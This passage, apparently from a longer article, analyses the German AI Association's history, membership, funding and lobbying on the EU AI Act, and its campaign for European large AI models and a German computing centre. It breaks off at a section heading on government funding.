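# The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

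## Founding, membership and first positions on AI regulation, 2018 to early 2021

The KI Bundesverband, or German AI Association, is a Berlin-based association of companies, mostly startups and small firms, that develop and sell artificial intelligence. It lobbies at state, federal and EU level, and it published positions on European AI regulation before the EU had a draft law, during the negotiations and after the law took effect. These positions make it possible to compare what small AI companies asked for at each stage with what they got.

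The European Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems only if they meet strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III), or if it is part of a product covered by existing EU safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I). Chatbot providers must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and most other software faces almost no new duties.

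The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, has the heaviest duties. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties. Foundation models, large models that other companies adapt to many uses, fit badly into a scheme that regulates systems by their use, and lawmakers added separate rules for them during the negotiations.

The European Commission drafts EU laws, the Parliament and the Council of national governments each amend the draft, and all three negotiate the final text in what is called the trilogue. A German association can therefore lobby the EU institutions in Brussels or the German government, which has a vote in the Council.

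### From charity to business association

The KI Bundesverband dates from 16 March 2018. Fabian Beringer, Jörg Bienert and Rasmus Rothe formed its first board. Its original statutes, the *Satzung des KI-Bundesverbands e.V.*, limited it to charitable purposes, namely education and the general promotion of the democratic state. Making recommendations to lawmakers was one means of pursuing them. Applicants for membership had to show that their core activity was based mainly on AI.

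The board described the association rather differently a few months later. In the foreword to the KI Bundesverband's first policy paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), the board named better conditions for member companies as a goal, along with helping German industry compete and joining the debate on ethics. That is the work of a trade association, and the association changed its legal form to match in 2022.

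On 26 September 2022 a founding assembly in Berlin created a second body, the Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V. Its purpose, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Satzung des „Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V.“* (2023), is to promote AI and its members' professional interests, and to act politically on their behalf. The charity gave way to this new association rather than simply rewriting its own aims, and the handover lasted well over a year.

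The Lobbyregister, Germany's public register of lobbying towards the Bundestag and the federal government, shows when the change from the old body to the new one took place. The old body registered in February 2022, and its last entry, the Lobbyregister's *KI Bundesverband e.V.* (2023), already lists it as a business association. The new body's first entry, the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V.* (2023), dates from 25 October 2023. The old body left the register on 26 February 2024. For four months, which included the end of the AI Act trilogue, both were registered at the same address, and Bienert, Rothe and the managing director, Daniel Abbou, held office in both.

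Tax law is a plausible reason for the change. A German charity may take political positions only to further its charitable purposes, and lobbying for the commercial interests of member companies is hard to reconcile with that rule. The charitable work continues in a subsidiary, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH (the AKI academy). The new association wholly owns the academy, whose stated purpose is to promote science and research.

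### Members and leadership

The association had more than 50 member companies in June 2018 and about 250 in January 2021. The old body reported 442 members on 23 February 2023, and the new one reported 393 on 30 August 2023. The lower figure may only mean that some members had not yet moved across. Membership was 439 at the end of that year, according to the 2024 version of the association's Lobbyregister entry, and 635 on 31 May 2026, according to the 2026 version. Of those 635, 569 were companies or other organisations and 66 were individuals. Two weeks later the association reported more than 650 member companies in a press release, which is correct only if individuals are counted as companies.

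Bienert, a partner at the firm Alexander Thamm, led the association throughout the making of the AI Act. Beringer left the board in November 2021 (KI Bundesverband, 2021), while Bienert and Rothe stayed. In November 2025 the members elected Rothe, co-founder of the AI startup builder Merantix, as chair. Bienert became a deputy managing director of the association, together with Vanessa Just, until then the board member for finance.

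Two of the other four board members, Annika von Mutius and Robert Kilian, had already served under Bienert. The KI Bundesverband (2025) presented the four the next day. They come from the recruitment startup Empion, the model developer Black Forest Labs, the legal AI company Noxtua and Signatrix, which sells computer vision to retailers. Their interests in the AI Act differ. Black Forest Labs develops foundation models, so the rules for those models affect it directly. Kilian, who works for Noxtua and is responsible for regulation on the board, also founded a company that tests AI systems. Such companies can earn money from duties that other members would like reduced.

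The same meeting changed the membership rules. Until then, a full member had to devote a substantial part of its activity to developing, selling or applying AI. Under the KI Bundesverband's revised *Satzung* (2026), adopted on 27 November 2025, a full member needs only some activity in developing or selling AI, and any company with an AI development department of at least ten full-time staff also qualifies. Full members must now have their administrative seat in Germany, whereas previously they "should" have it there. Under these rules, a German subsidiary of an American technology company could apply, but the managing directors decide on admission and rejected applicants cannot appeal.

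In June 2026 the association named its first 15 corporate members, among them the engine maker DEUTZ, the coffee retailer Tchibo and the IT company CANCOM. The KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026) presents corporate membership as a bridge between companies that develop AI and companies that use it. Corporate membership also creates a conflict of interest within the association. Under the AI Act, a startup that sells a high-risk system is a provider and a manufacturer that buys it is usually a deployer, and each gains if the other carries more of the duties.

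Every full member has one vote, whatever its size, so the newcomers, with 15 of more than 600 votes, cannot outvote the other members for now. But full members, unlike supporting and associate members, can also stand for the board, which has at most five seats. Whether the association still represents startups will depend more on who holds those seats and who funds it than on the number of votes.

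### Money and staff

An undated membership page of the KI Bundesverband lists annual fees of €100 to €450 for AI companies, depending on staff size, and €5,000 to €20,000 for corporate partners, depending on turnover. Investors pay no fee. The association's fee income for 2025 was between €180,001 and €190,000, or roughly €300 per member, which is within the range for AI companies.

The AKI academy, which has its own entry in the register (Lobbyregister, *Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH*, 2026), has 19 members, all organisations. It took in €150,001 to €160,000 in fees in 2025, about €8,000 per member. The largest payers were REWE Digital (the digital arm of a supermarket group), the logistics company Kühne & Nagel and the farm machinery maker Claas, which each paid more than a tenth of the total. Big companies outside the AI industry were thus paying the subsidiary almost as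 much as several hundred members paid the association, and did so before the statutes let such companies in as full members.

The association reported spending €70,001 to €80,000 on lobbying in 2025, with one full-time post. For 2023, the year of the trilogue, it had reported at most €10,000 and three quarters of a post. These are very small sums for a body that commented on every stage of a major EU law, but the German register does not cover lobbying of the Commission or the European Parliament. In a May 2025 entry in the Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), the academy stated that it did most of the association's lobbying. By June 2026 the wording had changed, and the academy described itself as doing this work "in addition". It also reported €70,001 to €80,000 and one post for 2025. If the two entries do not count the same costs twice, the two together spent about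 €140,000 to €160,000 that year and employed the equivalent of two people.

Public money makes up most of the academy's income. Its six grants for 2025 add up to between €1.60 million and €1.66 million, more than eight times the association's fee income:

| Funder | Project | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control | AI Village, an innovation campus, under aid for coal regions | €990,001 to €1,000,000 |
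| Federal economics ministry | Mittelstand-Digital Zentrum Franken, a network for smaller firms | €190,001 to €200,000 |
| European Commission | LLM Bridge, events and a study on European language models | €180,001 to €190,000 |
| European Commission | Deploy AI | €170,001 to €180,000 |
| Federal economics ministry | EU-SAI / soofi, consortium leadership | €70,001 to €80,000 |
| European Commission | TrustLLM | €1 to €10,000 |

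Die KI Stiftung, a foundation in Heilbronn, gave another €180,001 to €190,000. The grants pay for named projects, and the entry contains no sign that they finance lobbying or shape the association's positions. But the association lobbies the Commission and the economics ministry, among others, and both help fund its subsidiary.

The association also belongs to the European AI Forum, a federation of national AI associations that is legally a Belgian international non-profit. The Forum takes part in the AI Act debate under its own name. For instance, it submitted feedback to the Commission in August 2021. Abbou, the association's managing director, has also served as the Forum's president. When the two bodies take the same position, they should not count as two independent sources of support for it.

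### The first demands, 2018 and 2019

Regulation was a minor theme at the start. The association's 2018 policy paper, which more than 40 members wrote without pay, set out a nine-point plan that was mostly about funding, research and education. The association asked for at least €5 billion more a year in public and private finance for AI startups and small firms, at least €1 billion a year for a pan-European programme of high-risk research, and at least another €1 billion a year for joint projects between AI companies and established industry. It also wanted a research hub with at least 1,000 researchers and compulsory lessons in data from the third year of school.

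The €7 billion far exceeds the paper's own estimate of federal AI funding, about €27 million a year for 2018 to 2021. The figures are not fully comparable, since part of the €7 billion was to come from private investors and other European states. Still, the gap suggests that in 2018 the association saw its problem more as a shortage of capital than as an excess of rules.

The KI Bundesverband asked for sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, and for regulation that would have an expiry date and be updated with the help of experts. It complained that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016, was unclear and in places restrictive. Yet elsewhere in the paper, members proposed a public campaign on the GDPR's benefits for citizens, because people who feel in control of their data may accept AI more readily. The association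 also supported compulsion where it helped its members, and wanted mandatory open-data pools with data from private companies as well as the state.

In early 2019 members developed a quality seal for AI, the KI-Gütesiegel, with guidelines for a "human-centered and human-compatible" use of the technology. The association cited the seal in its *Position Paper on EU-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) to argue that European AI companies had committed themselves to European values without a law, and that customers chose them for it. This evidence is thin. The association named no company that held the seal and no customer who had asked for it, and guidelines that an industry writes for itself don't show whether its products follow them.

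### The nine-point plan of January 2021

The position paper of January 2021 contains a new nine-point plan, this time entirely about regulation. The Commission had published a white paper on AI the year before and was preparing its proposal. The association accepted that developers faced "great legal uncertainty" and wanted a clear legal framework, in part because the lack of one made it harder to raise money. But it rejected the form the framework was about to take, writing that a general AI law was "not feasible".

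Its alternative had several parts. Lawmakers should rely on existing law for cars, health care, aviation, energy and transport, and update it where necessary. Where that law was missing or insufficient, as with face recognition and autonomous driving, they should grade each new use by its risk and regulate only those with high risk. For the grading the association offered eleven criteria:

- For training data: is the data set fixed or does it keep changing, does the developer control it or can outsiders manipulate it, and does it contain personal data or only machine data?
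- For the algorithm: does the developer train it once or continuously, and can people explain its results?
- For the data that the finished system works on: how much does the data fluctuate, who controls it, and is it personal?
- For the output: is it a recommendation or an automatic decision, does it lead to a physical action, and does it affect people or only machines and processes?

The eleven questions are sensible, though three are repeats, leaving eight. The German AI Association gave no weights or threshold for combining the answers, so two assessors could follow the scheme and classify the same model differently. For example, a credit-scoring model that a bank trains once, can explain easily and uses only to advise a clerk looks safe on stability, transparency and automation, but risky on personal data and the effect on people. The AI Act later put credit scoring of individuals on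 its list of high-risk uses. A list is less refined, but startups can tell from it how their systems are classified, which gives them the legal certainty the association had asked for.

The association argued against a general AI law on the grounds that no clear legal line separates AI from other algorithms and that developers rarely label their software as AI. It said lawmakers would have to inspect the code of every program to find out whether the law applied, and that any AI law would end up covering "every digital process".

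The argument was right that the boundary is blurred, and the EU did struggle with it. The AI Act defines an AI system mainly by its capacity to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and in February 2025 the Commission had to publish separate guidelines on which software that covers. But the conclusion does not follow. Tax authorities rely on companies' declarations and check some of them, and AI regulators could do the same, because a developer knows whether its product contains a trained model. A wide definition also does limited harm when a law's duties depend on use, since a program with no risky use faces few duties or none.

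The association's own scheme also needed the definition of AI that it called impossible. An assessor would have to establish that software contained an AI model before asking whether the model retrained continuously or whether its results could be explained. The plan would also limit regulation to "AI systems that bear high risk", which requires deciding what counts as an AI system.

The association wanted regulation to use human performance as the benchmark. A machine should not have to meet a higher standard of accuracy, proof or freedom from bias than a worker who does the same task with a handbook. Its example was driving, where it cited an American figure that human error causes around 94% of serious crashes. The principle has some force, because a rule that keeps a safer machine off the road for being imperfect leads to more deaths. But the 94% figure does not measure how many crashes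 automated cars would cause if they replaced human drivers. In many offices nobody has measured how often staff make mistakes or discriminate, so there is no benchmark to meet. A biased hiring system also affects more applicants than a biased recruiter at one company, because it repeats the same error at every company that buys it.

The argument that mattered most to the members was about cost. The association cited a 2020 study by Christian Peukert and colleagues to argue that the GDPR had hurt small advertising companies more than large ones and raised the market share of Google and Facebook. This is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs legal advice and documentation whether it has ten customers or ten million, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.

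The comparison with the GDPR is weaker as a forecast of an AI law's effects. The GDPR applies to almost every company that handles personal data, and the evidence comes from online advertising, which depends on such data. A law that places heavy duties only on high-risk uses spares most small companies. But the worry was justified for startups that sold software for hiring or medical diagnosis, which were among the companies with the most to lose.

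The GDPR example supports the German AI Association's narrower demand that rules be proportionate to risk and that small companies get concrete examples they can apply without a legal department. It does not support the association's preference for sector law. Rules for medical devices or cars have fixed costs too, and a startup that sells one model to hospitals, carmakers and energy companies would have to keep track of revisions to several laws at once.

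## Lobbying on the AI Act from proposal to adoption, 2021 to 2024

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the kind of general AI law that the association had called unfeasible three months earlier. The association stopped contesting the principle of such a law and turned to its details. On 6 August 2021 it joined AI associations from France, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Slovenia and Croatia in submitting the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The seven associations welcomed the risk-based approach but objected that the definition of AI could cover almost any software, and that small companies would struggle to work out which risk class their products were in.

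They also asked for the bans and duties to cover any technology with an equivalent effect, because otherwise a company could escape the law by building the same product with other techniques. This request is hard to reconcile with a narrower definition of AI. The narrower definition would exclude a credit-scoring program made of hand-written rules, but the equivalence clause would bring it back under the law.

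The Commission planned sandboxes supervised by public authorities. The associations wanted startups to set up their own sandboxes under a code of conduct, without compulsory supervision, and to comply in full only once a product had found its market. A product at that stage already has users, so employers could have used a startup's hiring software to reject applicants before anyone outside the company had checked it.

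The associations asked for a stricter law on biometric surveillance. The draft banned the police from identifying people live in public spaces, except when investigating certain crimes. The associations wanted to remove these exceptions and extend the ban to identification from recordings and to private companies acting for public authorities.

### How many startups are high-risk?

The Commission had estimated that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The association's main evidence against this figure was Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which appliedAI, a Munich initiative for the use of AI in business, started and published. The association was one of six national AI organisations that contributed, and Bienert co-signed the foreword.

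Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, 113 startups from six countries answered the survey. Of these, 45% considered their main product general-purpose AI, and between 33% and 50% classed it as high-risk. The 50% figure presumably includes startups that were unsure. Of the 63 that estimated their compliance costs, half expected €160,000 to €330,000, which was within the Commission's range, and about a fifth expected more. The startups therefore disagreed with the Commission mainly about how many companies the law would burden, and less about the cost per company.

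The survey also covered 15 venture capital firms, of which 11 (73%) expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. Liebl and Klein report 14 answers to this question, but no whole number of firms out of 14 comes to 73%. Most of the figures on investors are based on similarly few answers.

The summary also appears to misstate the share of startups that were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. It gives 16%, but the detailed results show about 12%, and 16% is the share that expected the Act to help their business. The German AI Association repeated the 16% figure on its own website.

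The sample has larger problems. The startups chose to take part, and those worried about the Act had more reason to do so. They also classified themselves, although 35% had not looked into the Act before the survey. Liebl and Klein acknowledged that they did not control for how well respondents knew the law.

A better test is *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a 2026 study in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe assessed 628 German AI startups under the final Act. Klein was again one of the researchers. They had an OpenAI model search the web for each startup's products, which produced 2,451 use cases. Five language models then voted on the risk class of each use case, and human reviewers checked the results. Each startup received the class of its riskiest use case. The researchers could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, they classified 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 (26.3%) as having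 only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk.

The claim the association had promoted was therefore right about the direction, but its number was too high. Even if all 69 unclassified startups were high-risk, the share would be 33.6%, at the bottom of the survey's range. The true share may well be below 25.4%, because the researchers did not apply the Article 6(3) exemptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

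The Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concluded that this range does not apply to German AI startups, which is true, but it counted startups with at least one high-risk application. The startups had about four use cases each, so the share of high-risk applications could be much lower than 25%.

### Article 28b and the trilogue paper of July 2023

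The Commission's 2021 draft contained no articles on foundation models. The Parliament added the term in June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, along with a new Article 28b (Taylor Wessing, 2023). The article would require developers of such models to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever the model's later use. They would have to check their training data for bias, limit energy use, register the model and give technical documentation to companies that built on it. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

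The association opposed this at once. That month, leaders of about 150 European companies published an open letter, which Bienert and Abbou signed for the KI Bundesverband. The signatories warned that the costs and liability risks would drive AI companies and investors out of Europe, and asked for a law that set only general principles and left the rest to an expert body. Rothe signed for his own company. Other signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, the founders of the French model developer Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

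The German AI Association made its detailed case in *Towards the finish line*, published in July 2023. It argued that the Act was meant to regulate uses, and that Article 28b abandoned this logic by regulating a technology. It added that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered foundation models, so nobody had estimated what the new duties would cost. The point about the impact assessment was fair, but it is a reason to do another assessment and does not show that the duties were wrong.

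The association proposed an outline of its own:

- Developers of foundation models would have "reasonable" duties on transparency and data governance. They would run benchmark tests designed and supervised by a certification authority, test cybersecurity to EU standards, add disclaimers, and show documentation to the authorities on demand.
- Commercial users of these models would have high-risk duties only if they deliberately used a model for a high-risk purpose. Their impact assessments would be lighter, and they would tell end users about the model's abilities and limits.

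The outline would still regulate models, because its supervised benchmark tests would apply regardless of how a model was later used. The association had objected to the same feature in Article 28b. The outline also gave documentation to the authorities but not expressly to the companies that build on a model, even though those companies needed it most.

Testimony from two companies in the paper shows why that mattered. Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, a German developer of large language models, called Article 28b an "inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility", arguing that a developer cannot reduce risks or prevent unlawful output without knowing what customers will do with the model. Sina Youn of super.AI, whose software extracts information from documents such as invoices, described the problem for companies that use another developer's model. When super.AI uses GPT-4, it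 depends on OpenAI to meet its legal duties but cannot be sure that OpenAI does. Youn asked whether super.AI would have to stop using a model if it suspected a breach, and who would then be liable.

The association printed both statements as evidence against the same draft, but the problems they describe need different remedies. Fewer duties for developers would help Aleph Alpha but leave super.AI knowing even less about the model it depends on. Youn also described super.AI as a deployer, although a company that sells a system built on someone else's model is normally its provider and has heavier duties than a deployer.

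In the foreword, Bienert predicted that American and Chinese technology companies would cope with any regulation and even ask for more, to keep out competitors. On foundation models, the American companies asked for less. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) published documents showing that Google wanted rules only for the most capable models in high-risk uses, and that Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Meta also objected to several of the duties and sent governments a 134-page table of suggested wording.

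Much of the July paper concerned the rest of the Act. The association wanted to limit the definition of AI to systems developed by training on data, and to cut the high-risk list to areas such as critical infrastructure and essential services. The shorter list would have exempted most hiring and education software from the high-risk requirements. The association also again proposed human performance as the benchmark, this time for deciding which systems pose a significant risk.

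### The dispute over tiers in November 2023

At the trilogue meeting of 24 October 2023, the negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with some duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they were considering independent audits for "very capable" models, a category that then covered about ten providers. One candidate criterion for the tiers was the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. The Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOPs comes from this criterion.

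By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, around a twelfth of the threshold. Computation is easy to measure before a model is released, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Better training methods also produce stronger models from the same computation.

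France, Germany and Italy rejected the tiers, and the talks broke down on 10 November. The three governments' paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Every developer would publish a model card describing what the model can do, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards. The governments would consider sanctions only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the breaches.

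France, Germany and Italy opposed the tier even though it would have covered mostly American companies. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if only the large ones had to follow the rules.

On 30 November, a week before the final trilogue, the German AI Association (2023) sided with the three governments on the tiers and called classification by FLOPs impractical and inflexible. But it supported "the spirit" of a Commission compromise that obliged model developers to inform the companies building on their models. It wanted a defined list of minimum requirements for a defined set of developers. This went further than self-regulation without sanctions, although the association did not openly reject the governments' plan.

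The association acknowledged that the two halves of the statement came from two groups of members. It noted its model developers' concerns about copyright rules, and then the concerns of companies that use the models. It said these companies were more numerous and often small.

A ten-person company might sell software for ranking job applicants, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company must document how its system works, test its accuracy and check it for discrimination. It can test the rankings, but it can't see what data OpenAI trained the model on or which tests OpenAI ran. If the software ranks women lower, the regulator and the rejected applicants will go to the company before they go to OpenAI.

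Article 28b would have required OpenAI to look for such risks itself and supply documentation. Under the three governments' plan, OpenAI would have published a model card and at first faced no penalty for a poor one, while the small company's duties would have been binding. The association's proposal would have legally required OpenAI to supply the documentation, but left the testing and the other high-risk duties to the small company.

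If the company builds on Aleph Alpha's model instead, a much smaller developer has to spend staff time on the same documentation and may expose its trade secrets. The association's members therefore had conflicting interests. The association had one good argument for its model developers to accept the duty anyway. Without documentation, customers would prefer developers rich enough to promise to cover customers' legal costs, and most of those developers were not European.

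The association proposed limiting the duties to a "clearly specified and defined set" of developers but did not give the criterion the law would need to decide who belongs to it. It also rejected computation as a criterion for the stricter tier.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had more than 2,200 members, from startups to almost all the global technology companies. In October 2023 Bitkom (2023) rejected the Parliament's rules for models and proposed regulating general-purpose systems instead, by which it meant directly usable applications. It gave the example of a model that can be adapted for both detecting skin cancer and screening job applicants. Skin colour matters for the diagnosis but must not affect the hiring decision, so the model's developer can't assess the risk in advance. But the developer can still report which skin colours the training data cover and how well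 the model performs on each, which customers need to know for either use.

Bitkom also wanted providers to give their customers technical documentation, but the two associations differed on where the duty applied. ChatGPT is a directly usable application, while the ten-person company builds on GPT-4, the model behind it. Bitkom's proposal would have left that company's supplier without a clear duty. On copyright, Bitkom (2023) wanted no requirements in the Act, whereas the KI Bundesverband accepted a duty to demonstrate compliance with existing law. On 23 November, Bitkom backed the three governments' plan and called tiered regulation a wrong turn. It did not ask for duties towards downstream companies in that statement.

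### The critics

Researchers and civil society groups criticized the three governments' plan within days. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objected that it exempted the most powerful models from government regulation and covered only the applications built on them. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, considered it little more than a declaration of ethical principles. That is slightly unfair, since the model cards were to be mandatory and a public body could check them, but a developer that ignored this requirement would initially have risked only publicity.

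The KI Bundesverband did not speak for all small technology companies when it opposed the tiers. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), an open letter of 26 November, cites the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which has 45,000 business members, as another body in favour of regulating foundation models. Davies's *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (2023) reported a poll of 1,000 people in four countries, in which more than 80% wanted model developers, rather than the small firms that use their models, to be liable for damage. YouGov published the poll, but it came from Control AI, which campaigns for regulation, so the figure deserves some caution.

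Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a lobby watchdog, concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been the deciding influence. It drew on research by the German group LobbyControl, which counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, from June to November 2023. Andrulis also attended the cabinet's retreat in August. In its lobby papers, Aleph Alpha demanded regulation of applications but not models, a position the government then adopted.

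This is good evidence of access and makes influence likely. It does not show how much difference Aleph Alpha made, because Bitkom and many others made the same demand and the government had its own reasons to want a German AI champion. In an internal memo of April 2023, officials had already advised the economics ministry to make itself "visible" on AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory did not name the KI Bundesverband in either of its two reports. It criticised the large American companies, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the governments that supported them. Part of this criticism could also apply to the association, since its leaders signed the June letter that the watchdog attacked and it published Aleph Alpha's case against Article 28b. But the charge of pushing all the work onto small users does not fit its November statement well, because the statement asked for duties on developers. Nor can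 the statement have shaped the three governments' paper, which they had finished by 18 November.

The industry's central reply to the critics was that harm arises from how a model is used, not from the model itself. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation. In a joint statement ten days later, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), several technology associations complained of unclear definitions and scope. The argument about use is sound for a hiring tool but weaker for a defect in the model itself, because every product built on the model inherits the defect and the developer is best placed to find it.

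### What the association got

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The final text compares with the association's demands as follows:

| Demand | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Define AI as systems trained on data | No. The definition also covers logic- and knowledge-based systems that draw inferences, but not software that only executes rules written by people |
| Shorten the high-risk list | Mostly no. Hiring and education stay on it, but a provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk and does not profile people |
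| Leave out products that sector law covers | Cars and aircraft largely yes, as in the 2021 draft. Medical devices no |
| Relax the requirement for complete, error-free training data | Yes. It applies "to the best extent possible" |
| No tier for powerful models | No. Models above 10^25 FLOPs owe extra duties |
| Documentation for companies that build on a model | Yes, except for most free, open-source models below the threshold |
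| No copyright duties beyond existing law | Partly. Developers need a policy for complying with copyright law, but must also publish a summary of their training data |
| Sandboxes run by startups | No. Authorities supervise them, and small companies get priority access |
| A wider ban on biometric surveillance | No. Exceptions for serious crimes remain, and the police may identify people from recordings under conditions |

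The documentation duty mattered most to the majority of members, but the association deserves little credit for it. Article 28b had contained such a duty since June, and the Commission's compromise already included one when the association endorsed that compromise.

The tier that the association had fought had little effect on its model developers at first. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 met the threshold. Andrulis called the final version "fine" and credited last-minute improvements. Euro Security's *EU member states want to approve AI Act today* reported Bitkom's complaint that the rules for general-purpose models were rigid and departed unnecessarily from the risk-based approach. The KI Bundesverband continued to oppose the threshold and in 2026 asked the EU to delete it.

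In January 2024 the German government was still hesitating to approve the deal. The KI Bundesverband (2024) responded on 26 January with "some astonishment". It still disliked the definition of AI and expected corrections after adoption. But it warned that rejection could do more damage, because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission would leave companies uncertain for months about how to introduce AI products. Preferring adoption to further uncertainty was reasonable for startups whose customers were already delaying purchases.

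The same statement differed from the association's earlier position on surveillance. In 2021 the association had wanted the AI Act to ban biometric identification in public spaces, without exceptions for particular crimes. It now called the surveillance of public spaces mainly a matter of security policy, which the responsible bodies should settle separately. The member states approved the Act on 2 February 2024, with Germany in favour.

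## The campaign for European AI models, computing power and startup funding, 2021 to 2026

While the association lobbied on the AI Act, it also campaigned for public money so that Europe could train its own large AI models and Germany could build a computing centre for them. The campaign began in 2021, two years before the Parliament added Article 28b. By 2026 the association was itself coordinating the development of a language model.

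### LEAM: from appeal to feasibility study

In summer 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which outperformed every earlier language model. OpenAI achieved this with huge amounts of data, money and computing power. Bienert feared that a few foreign companies would dominate the technology, as Google dominates web search. In his foreword to the KI Bundesverband's 2023 feasibility study, *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*, he asked readers to imagine that Elon Musk had bought Google's parent company and to consider whether they could manage without its services.

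The association presented its Large European AI Models (LEAM) initiative in Brussels in June 2021. On 5 October, during the German parties' first coalition talks, it asked the next government for computing infrastructure that researchers, industry and startups would share (*Deutsches KI-Ökosystem fordert die zukünftige Bundesregierung zu schnellem Handeln auf*, 2021). The 17 listed participants and supporters included Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha and researchers from Fraunhofer and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

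The association followed this in June 2022 with a concept paper, written with about 40 representatives of business, research and society. The paper estimated the cost at about €300 million, plus €20 million a year to run the centre. The economics ministry then commissioned a feasibility study from the association, which published it on 24 January 2023 (KI Bundesverband, 2023).

The association led the study and worked with DFKI, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, the internet industry association eco, two law firms and three AI companies. Two of the companies had ties to the association's board. Bienert was a partner at Alexander Thamm, and Merantix Momentum belongs to the group that Rothe co-founded.

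### The evidence for dependence

The researchers looked at 125 foundation models published since 2017. American developers had produced 73% of them and Chinese developers 15%. The only German model in the comparison was Aleph Alpha's Luminous. This shows that Europe was behind, but not that German industry suffered from it. For that claim the association listed five shortcomings of foreign models:

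- **Content:** they cover German and European law, business and culture poorly.
- **Language:** they work best in English or Chinese.
- **Availability:** their licences restrict how companies may adapt and use them.
- **Security and reliability:** customers' data may not stay confidential, and nobody guarantees that a model will remain available.
- **Ethics:** their output can be biased or offensive, and customers need to be able to build in their own corrections.

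The association's argument about language was partly weak. It cited research on how language shapes human thought, and concluded that only models made for German could capture German culture. But that research is about people, and developers can test how well a model handles German, whoever built it.

To measure demand, the association sent a questionnaire to 373 of its members and 25 contacts of Merantix Momentum. It received 71 replies (18%), mostly from companies with fewer than 100 staff. About 66% of respondents used foundation models or intended to. The Decoder's *German initiative aims to build a European AI infrastructure* overstated this result by reporting that two thirds were already working with them.

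The companies that did not use foundation models, apparently 24 judging by the percentages, also said what would change their minds. About 14 named lower costs, and equally many named open-source models and available data. Nine named computing infrastructure, and six named the lack of European models. More of these companies were therefore concerned with cost and openness than with whether a model was European.

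Interviews with 29 people, mostly from large companies such as Siemens, BASF and Volkswagen, produced better evidence. The large companies wanted to adapt existing foundation models rather than develop their own, but the developers offered these models only through online interfaces, so a company would have had to send sensitive data out of Europe. They also wanted models for particular industries. Bayer, for example, reported that data from American and European patients differ.

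### The proposed computing centre

The planners wanted about 4,500 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train models, and a power supply of about 4 megawatts. They calculated that the same work would fully occupy Germany's most powerful research computers for almost two years. American and Chinese cloud companies had some of the capacity, but the planners objected that customers would find it hard to leave them and that data protection would suffer.

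They advised against a new building, which could take three years, and recommended renting space in an existing data centre. Although the machine was meant to secure Germany's digital sovereignty, they included providers in Norway, Finland, Sweden and Iceland, because Nordic electricity cost 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with at least 20 in Germany.

A "LEAM AI service centre" would train open-source models, adapt them for customers and sell computing time to companies, startups, public authorities and researchers. It could own its computer or buy computing capacity from an outside provider. The planners compared public, private and mixed funding, and many of the companies they interviewed were open to a joint venture.

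The Decoder reported a total cost of €350 to €400 million. The planners also estimated running costs of €400,000 to €500,000 a month, but this appears to cover only rent, at €100 to €120 per kilowatt. Electricity for a constant 4-megawatt load would add about €584,000 a month at their own price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would bring running costs to more than twice their estimate, though still within the concept paper's €20 million a year.

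### What the government funded

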